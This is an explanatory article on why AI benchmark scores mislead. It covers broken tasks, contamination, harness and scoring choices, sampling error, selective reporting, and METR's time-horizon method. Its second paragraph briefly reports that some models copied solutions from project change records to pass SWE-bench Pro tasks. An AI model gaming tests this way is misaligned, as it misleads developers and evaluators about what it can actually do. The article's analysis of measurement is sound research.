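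When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

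The pass rate of frontier models on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A system that passes 80.3% fails about 144 tasks. The lower count of broken tasks is 200, so the system must have passed at least 56 of them. It may have guessed what an unfair test required. It may also have passed with incomplete work, because some tests check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Or it may have had access to the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The errors in SWE-bench Pro thus both raise and lower scores, and it is not clear from the published figures which effect is larger.

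Faulty tasks also affect comparisons between companies. PitchBook based part of its high rating of Anthropic on a lead of 10.6 points over OpenAI on SWE-bench Pro, which would be about 77 of the public tasks. The lead could still be real, since faulty tasks need not favour either company, but it is much smaller than the number of broken tasks, which is 200 or more. OpenAI had a motive to discredit a benchmark on which a rival was ahead, but its criticism has some independent support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* informally audited the whole set and found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

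FrontierMath had a similar problem, although mathematicians wrote and vetted its questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported errors of any kind in 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so the faulty version had understated what the models could do.

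A correction of this size also breaks the trend line, because scores from before and after it come from different tests. Benjamin Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, and AI reached 94% by September 2026. The correction may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. If a third of the old problems were impossible to get right, a system that solves 94% of sound problems would have scored about 63% on the old version, still nearly twice the forecast.

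### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone cheating. For example, the projects behind SWE-bench are public, and many developers train models on their code and release notes. Bean and colleagues consider contamination "basically inevitable" because training datasets are too large to clean thoroughly.

Testers can look for signs that a model saw a benchmark's tasks in training by checking whether it can reproduce them. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each SWE-bench Verified task and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted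 a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this.

Such recall proves that a model saw those tasks in training, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained from them. A model that can't recall the tasks may also have benefited from seeing them, just as a student who has seen an exam in advance may do better without being able to recite it.

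Success on a task that should be nearly impossible is another clue that a model is relying on memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such tasks. In one, which involved the Django software, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model mentioned in its written reasoning that the setting might have been added around Django 4.1, and it used the setting in its solution. An unstated requirement would normally make a benchmark understate ability, because a solver working from the description alone has little chance of meeting it. Here it had the opposite effect, because it favored a model that remembered the release notes.

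Testers can also write new questions that resemble the old ones and see whether scores fall, as they did for GSM8K. They need to check that the new questions are no harder, perhaps by trying both sets on people, or they may mistake extra difficulty for contamination. Some designers put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files. A developer can then remove any document that contains it, and a model that can complete the string has probably seen the files. Neither use works if someone copies the questions to another website without the string.

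The most thorough precaution is to keep the questions private or write new ones for each round. A model cannot have picked up an unpublished question from the web, so a high score is much less likely to come from memorised answers. OpenAI now favours tests such as GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. FrontierMath's problems are also unpublished.

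A model tested on a private benchmark can still have learned from very similar questions, since people who write new problems often reuse known ideas. A developer who tests many versions of a model on the same private benchmark and keeps the best scorers will also gradually fit the model to that benchmark, even if the developer never sees a question. And if a model runs only on its developer's computers, the examiner has to send the questions there. Epoch discloses that OpenAI supports FrontierMath. Outsiders have to trust the two organisations about who can see the problems and how they are used, though the support is not evidence of misuse.

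Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone can inspect the public part of SWE-bench Pro, so a member of an online forum could audit it. Few people outside Epoch could check FrontierMath, and the correction came more than a year after the original base set was complete.

### Scores that rise together

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that no claim about AI progress depends on a single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index requires scores to rise together, and they tend to do so even on tests with different designers and faults. An error in one answer key or a leak from one dataset cannot explain a rise across dozens of tests.

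Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, provide some of the best evidence on the extent to which this defence is correct. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If the labels are right, two tests of reasoning should rank models more similarly than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge do. But among tests of capability, those with different labels often agreed as strongly in their rankings as those with the same label.

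They checked this with item-response theory, which estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together. A statistical model with a single ability score predicted answers on reasoning and knowledge tests about as well as one with separate scores for each. The method can detect a difference when there is one, since it clearly separated tests of whether a system refuses harmful requests from tests of whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones.

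In a comparison of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did. Some tests also seemed to be mislabelled. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model reads only that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

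These results support the claim that models have improved broadly but weaken claims about which ability has improved. When a company announces a higher "reasoning" score, that score may mostly reflect the same overall improvement as its "knowledge" score. Desai and colleagues caution that they did not remove this dominant general dimension, which could hide real differences between abilities that more data and computing power happen to improve together.

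A shared fault could also raise many scores together. All public benchmarks face contamination, and a larger training dataset is likely to contain more of their questions. The defence of benchmarks is therefore stronger if scores also rise on new tests that are hard to train for, and scores on several of these have risen quickly. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, though its results depend heavily on the harness used to run the model. SWE-bench Pro is a weaker example because of its broken tasks and copied solutions.

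FrontierMath is more persuasive. Its problems are unpublished, a typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the correction removed many of the known errors. A score of 94% is unlikely to come from memorised answers, so it is strong evidence that AI can solve very hard mathematics problems it has not seen before. It is weaker evidence about mathematical research, which also involves deciding which questions are worth asking and working on problems whose answers nobody knows. Developers can also train a model on thousands of similar problems, even though the test questions are private. This gives the model a real skill, but it may improve more slowly at work without such a supply of practice problems.

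## How test conditions and scoring change a result

A model can get several different scores on the same benchmark, all of them correct, even when the questions are sound and secret. The score depends on the harness, the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the people whose results define 100%.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that grew out of François Chollet's grid puzzles. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal from what happens after each move. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on 55 unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

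The two runs differed in what the model could remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it writes in its replies, but it loses the hidden reasoning it did before replying. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it carries the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

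ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the gain therefore probably came from how the harness handled the record of earlier moves. On the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

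ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to compare across companies because every model faces the same conditions. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without special help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, shows why its designers distrust harnesses built for particular games. Researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

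This evidence is weaker against the Provider Adapter, which is not built around puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for such a harness in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and compacted its history. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. Without them, the model had to work out the game again at every move, and it could no longer see its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed a large gain too, and the foundation now reports both results.

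OpenAI's argument is strongest when models are compared with people. A person playing these games remembers why she made her last move, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning imposes a handicap that no human player had. Although the Standard harness applies the same rules to every model, it also does more harm to a model trained to rely on hidden reasoning than to one that reasons in its visible output.

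The Provider Adapter result shows how well Astra can play with the memory its developer designed, but measuring how fast models are improving requires the same harness throughout. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a very large gain in one generation. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

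Spending limits are also a test condition. A November 2026 copy of ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 a run, but each of the 12 Astra runs in the table cost more than $17,000. If ARC Prize had enforced that cap in September, some or all of the scores might have been lower.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

An ARC-AGI-3 score is not the share of games a system finishes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number a person took:

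level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the system's count. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level 5 worth five times as much as level 1. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

Suppose a system plays a five-level game. It matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. With each level weighted by its number, its game score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0) ÷ 15, or about 32%, although it completed four of the five levels. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this scoring rule a quadratic penalty on exploration. A system that completed every level with twice as many actions as the baseline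 would score 25%, and halving its actions would raise its score to 100%. Progress in efficiency therefore looks faster on this scale than on one without the square.

The scoring rule counts only actions that affect the game. A system can reason at any length between moves without losing points, so the score measures how much experience it needed, not how much computation it used. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at about $12.78 before bonuses.

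The same performance can get two different scores because the equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* differs from the official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) reproduces it. The equation applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow up to 1.32 for a level, while the scorer applies it afterwards. After releasing a preview, ARC Prize also changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player among those who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* estimates that this change and a higher cap together added only half a percentage point to scores.

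### Which humans set the standard

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people out of a panel of about ten finished each one. It does not mean that a typical person finishes them all. On the 25 public games, participants succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). On one game everyone who tried succeeded, but on another only two of 14 people did.

The baseline for each level comes only from the people who completed it, so on a level that most players fail, the "median player" is the median of the small minority who succeeded. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 objects that humans get 100% by definition, with no analysis of how the average person scores. OpenAI estimated from the published records of play that the average tester would score 48%.

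By that estimate, Astra's 62.7% would be above the average participant's score, though it is below the typical successful player's. The comparison is rough because the 48% comes from the public games and the 62.7% from the private ones, and ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. With the Provider Adapter, the choice of baseline hardly matters, because Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

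ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting for skill, and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. The bonus was the same however many moves a player took, so people who knew that the scoring counted moves might have set a stricter baseline. ARC Prize also excluded a small number of participants who skipped quickly through the games, because it believed they had misunderstood the payment. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to learn what people can do when they try, but it makes the remaining group look better.

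A human average can also mislead if it comes from different questions than the AI's score. ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, had a widely quoted human average of 75%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that this figure mostly reflects the large set of public training tasks, which are easier than the tasks used to test AI. If so, a model that scored 70% on the test tasks could look worse than people even if it did better than they did on those tasks.

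Ordinary people are a good baseline for ARC-AGI-3 because its designers want to test learning that needs no special knowledge. They would be a poor baseline for a claim that AI can replace surgeons or tax lawyers, so METR times people who have the relevant skills. Even "expert level" can mean the level of a typical specialist or that of the best one.

### Finished work and partial credit

A scoring rule can change a result as much as a harness can. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether AI can carry out long jobs on a desktop computer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that it has 108 jobs, with a median human completion time of about 1.6 hours. Examiners can use binary scoring, which counts only the jobs a system completes in full, or partial scoring, which averages the credit it earns on every job.

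*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) adds partial credit because binary scoring gives an agent that did nothing useful the same mark as one that did nearly everything but missed a final check. It divides each job into checkpoints, about 27 on average. In an extreme case, a system that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every job would score 96% under partial scoring and 0% under binary scoring.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that a single system, Qwen-CUA-Max, scored 21.2% under the binary rule and 53.3% under the partial rule. Another model scored 20.6% under the binary rule, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for Astra under the partial rule. Astra's score is more than three times as high, but if partial scoring raised the other model's score by about as much as it raised Qwen-CUA-Max's, well over half of the 52-point gap would come from the change of rule. Astra would still be ahead by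 roughly 19 points.

The set of jobs can also change. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results for the 82 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 jobs that run offline. A headline can use the name "OSWorld 2.0" for a score on either set.

Binary scores can also make steady improvement look sudden. If each of a job's 27 steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any mistake spoils the job, the chance of finishing is *p*²⁷. Raising *p* from 80% to 90% lifts the binary score only from 0.2% to 6%, but the score reaches 25% when *p* is 95% and 76% when *p* is 99%.

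When researchers were debating whether larger models gained new abilities abruptly, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method can create the appearance of a jump. GPT-3 models seemed to improve abruptly at arithmetic as they got larger when answers counted only if every digit was right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for nearly right answers, the same outputs showed gradual improvement. Binary scores are still useful when only a fully correct result has value. A payment sent to the wrong account is no use even if every other step was correct, so an employer may correctly see a sudden change in what the system is good for. But a jump in a binary score is weak evidence of a jump in the underlying skill.

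### One attempt or many

A system with an independent 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Which figure is more informative depends on whether anyone can recognise the correct attempt. A computer can check a formal proof, so failed attempts waste only time and money, but a customer who receives ten different tax returns has no similar way to tell which one is correct.

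Other tests require success on every attempt. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts at AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average score on a single attempt could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

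### Sampling error

Luck affects a score even when the test conditions are identical. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave two AI systems ten runs each at breaking into the same cyber range, a simulated computer network. One completed 3 runs and the other 6. Luck could account for some of that difference, so the second system may not be twice as good.

The evidence that one system is better is weak. Together they completed 9 of the 20 runs. If they were equally good, and the nine completions fell among the 20 runs at random, one system or the other would get six or more of them about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.37). The result doesn't show that they are equal either. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the Institute would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each system to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

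A quicker guide is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured proportion and the true one:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error of a success rate *p* measured over *n* independent runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 3 successes out of 10 it is 14 percentage points, and for 6 out of 10 it is 15. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is 21 points, so the observed gap of 30 points is only 1.4 standard errors.

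The standard error formula is misleading when there are few runs and the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which Astra directed robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with modified software. For 10 out of 10, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the robot cannot fail. A robot with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all 10 attempts about one time in 18. The improvement is still fairly convincing, since Fisher's test gives *p* of about 0.03.

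The formula also assumes that the results are independent. Levels of the same ARC-AGI-3 game share rules, so a system that misunderstands the game may fail most of them. Counting every level as separate evidence would make the standard error too small. The formula doesn't cover anything outside the sample either. Repeated runs at one cyber range can't show how a system would do at another, or reveal an error in the answer key.

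ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain the 37-point gap between Astra's two headline results. If the 55 games are independent, the standard error of the 62.7% score is at most 6.5 points. However, the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter is small enough to be due to chance.

### Choosing which result to publish

Testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best score biases the result upward, because the best score is partly luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few large companies could test many private variants before a release and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes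 with these companies, but their statistical point doesn't depend on their motives.

If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest measured rating among them would, on average, be about two standard errors above their true rating, which is roughly the margin of error published with each rating. In the October 2026 rankings reproduced in ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the leading model had 1,525 points with a margin of 9. Nine extra points would have lifted the ninth-placed model to fifth. The leaderboard's operators replied to Singh and colleagues that a released model keeps collecting new votes, which reduce the effect of a lucky early score. That reply holds only if the released model is the one that earned the score. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version, according to TNW.

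Companies also choose the settings in their own comparison tables. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Sol's score on a hacking test doubled to 11.5%, a figure that came from a reasoning level OpenAI does not sell. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and some of the edits favoured Anthropic. However, readers cannot tell an innocent correction from a self-serving one unless the company says what it changed.

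A comparison made under unequal conditions can still support its conclusion. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model took over. Fable would have had to average about 75 points more on those nine tasks than on the others to close the gap, so the exclusion is unlikely to explain the lead. Fable also ran at its maximum setting, while Astra ran at one called "xhigh".

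### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Test conditions can also make AI look much weaker than it is. In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many commentators took as proof that language models cannot reason. The researchers tested "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size could be gradually increased. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In the other three, the solver ferries pairs of people across a river, swaps coloured checkers or rearranges blocks.

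On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model solved none, which Shojaee and colleagues called a complete collapse. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse.

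The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author alongside Alex Lawsen, who later said that he had written it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Two of its objections were still important. One was that some answers were too long for the models to write out. Solving a tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Apple required the model to list every one. For 15 disks, that is 32,767 moves, which would take more than 300,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at about ten per move. The models had a limit of 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models could write it.

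The other objection concerned the river puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple included such cases and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. Those zeros don't measure reasoning, just as failing a programming test doesn't measure programming ability if the test rejects every correct answer.

The output limit doesn't explain all of the failures. A ten-disk tower takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which is well within the limit, and the models were already failing at around that size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the task broken into smaller stages, and models still had trouble at around eight disks. It also tested only solvable versions of the river puzzle, and models could solve ones with more than 100 pairs. Lawsen's program is also weaker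 evidence than it looks, because textbooks have printed it for decades and a model could recall it.

All-or-nothing marking accounts for some of the suddenness, because it can make a small error rate look like a collapse. A solver that gets 99% of moves right, with independent errors, completes a five-disk tower 73% of the time, a seven-disk tower 28% of the time and a ten-disk tower almost never. At 99.9%, it would complete the ten-disk tower about 36% of the time. Many people would also make a mistake somewhere when writing out the ten-disk tower's 1,023 moves, but Apple didn't test people, so its results can't show whether the models were worse than humans at this.

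A narrower finding still holds. The models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, simple procedure, even with the instructions and enough room to finish. This was a weakness for any job with many steps, but it was not evidence of a permanent limit on reasoning. The ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 count against such a limit, because Astra had to discover the rules of unfamiliar games and then carry out long plans in them.

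## How METR's time horizon is measured

Apple's puzzles tested whether models could carry out a procedure over many steps. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests a similar ability on practical software work, but reports the result in hours instead of as a percentage. A system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

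A two-hour time horizon means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. People often misread the figure as the length of time an AI can work unsupervised. AI agents typically finish such tasks several times faster than the person does, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How a task gets its length

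METR's suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Marcus describes one of the longest in *The latest AI scaling graph*. The solver must write code that processes payments from different time zones and currencies without duplicating any. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and METR's data list the human time as 23 hours 37 minutes. Each task comes with a program that marks the result right or wrong.

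METR measures a task's length by timing hired professionals as they attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. METR excludes the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three people finish in 1, 3 and 9 hours, the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 3 hours, while the ordinary average is 4 hours 20 minutes. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% longer.

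For 29% of the tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate because it has no valid timing, for example when nobody or too few people succeeded.

### From model runs to a curve

Each model attempts each task six to eight times, and every run counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results, which Alexander Barry of METR sets out in a March 2026 note. With lengths counted in doublings, it is:

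*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

- *p* is the chance that the model completes a given task.
- *t* is the length of the task in human time.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.
- *β* is the slope, which shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- *e* is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The term log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* is the number of times *t* must double to reach *h*. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, this number is zero and *p* is 1/2. As tasks get longer, *p* falls along a stretched, backward S called a logistic curve. For each model, a computer finds the values of *h* and *β* that make that model's actual passes and failures most probable.

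METR sorts its 228 tasks into 79 families of similar tasks. It divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeatedly resamples families, tasks and runs at random and refits the curve each time.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knows which tasks are in the first group could rely on the model for those, but the horizon does not identify them.

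### A worked example

METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the whole curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings. The slope is therefore 1.39 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling, so the odds of success rise by about half each time a task's length halves.

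The same slope gives the task length for any other success rate. A 95% chance of success means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. Dividing 2.94 by the slope gives just over seven doublings, and halving 289 minutes that many times gives a 95% time horizon of about two minutes.

| Success rate | Task length on the same curve |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
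| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The rows at the ends of the table depend heavily on the curve's shape. METR has no 52-hour task, so the first row is an extrapolation. Kwa thinks measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, a perfect system would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

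Barry shows that the curve's assumed shape can mislead even near its middle. A logistic curve predicts that a capable model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. The curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter overall, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Barry edited the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. When Barry fitted other reasonable curves to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. The two-minute figure for Opus 4.5 is further out on the curve than the 50% and 80% horizons, so it is weak evidence about how often the model failed two-minute tasks.

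### Item-response theory and the flat stretch

METR's formula measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, instead infers both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students from the results. For example, a question counts as hard if even students who do well on other hard questions miss it. In the theory's simplest form, named after the mathematician Georg Rasch, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty.

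Nguyen and Fithian used this approach to check how closely human time follows difficulty for AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks with two statistical models. The first keeps METR's general approach but replaces the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that in this case can bend but never turn downwards. The second is a full item-response model, in which:

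difficulty of a task = *f*(log₂ *t*) + family effect + task effect

Here *f* is the spline. The family effect allows a group of similar tasks to be harder or easier for AI than their lengths suggest, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The model also accounts for repeated runs tending to agree. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, so eight runs of one task provide much less information than one run of each of eight different tasks.

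Nguyen and Fithian compared the models using cross-validation. They divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them, and tested its predictions on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. They kept families whole so that a model couldn't do well just because it had been fitted to a nearly identical task. They used a version of METR's curve in which all systems share one slope as the baseline, because Barry had found that it predicted better than separate slopes. Both new models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual systems the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the new models comes from the pooled results.

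The spline shows that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. For AI, a 20-minute task in this suite was only slightly harder than a 4-minute one. METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first jump was much easier. When many tasks of different lengths are about equally hard, a small gain in ability can be enough for a system to start succeeding at nearly all of them.

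The correction mostly affects systems from the period of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimates fall outside the 95% intervals on METR's chart. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the correction barely changes the horizons that people now use in forecasts. But it means the chart exaggerates how much ability improved while horizons rose from a few minutes to half an hour, compared with the periods just before and after.

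Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. METR fits the curves without using release dates, so the method does not build in the trend. When they plotted each system's estimated ability directly, suitably rescaled, the points almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

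### The people METR timed

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR relied on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". His complaint about sample size is fair for any single task. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task that one person finished in an hour could easily have a true length of 25 minutes or two and a half hours.

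Errors like these inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because tasks whose lengths METR overestimated are more likely to be among those with the longest recorded times. Barry's rough correction lowers recent 50% horizons by about 30%, but he can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It accepts that they lack context, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, and Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be too. Every horizon would be shorter if measured against these faster people. Pay can also affect timings, because someone on an hourly rate has less reason to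 hurry than someone who earns a bonus for speed. METR asks its contractors to work as quickly as possible.

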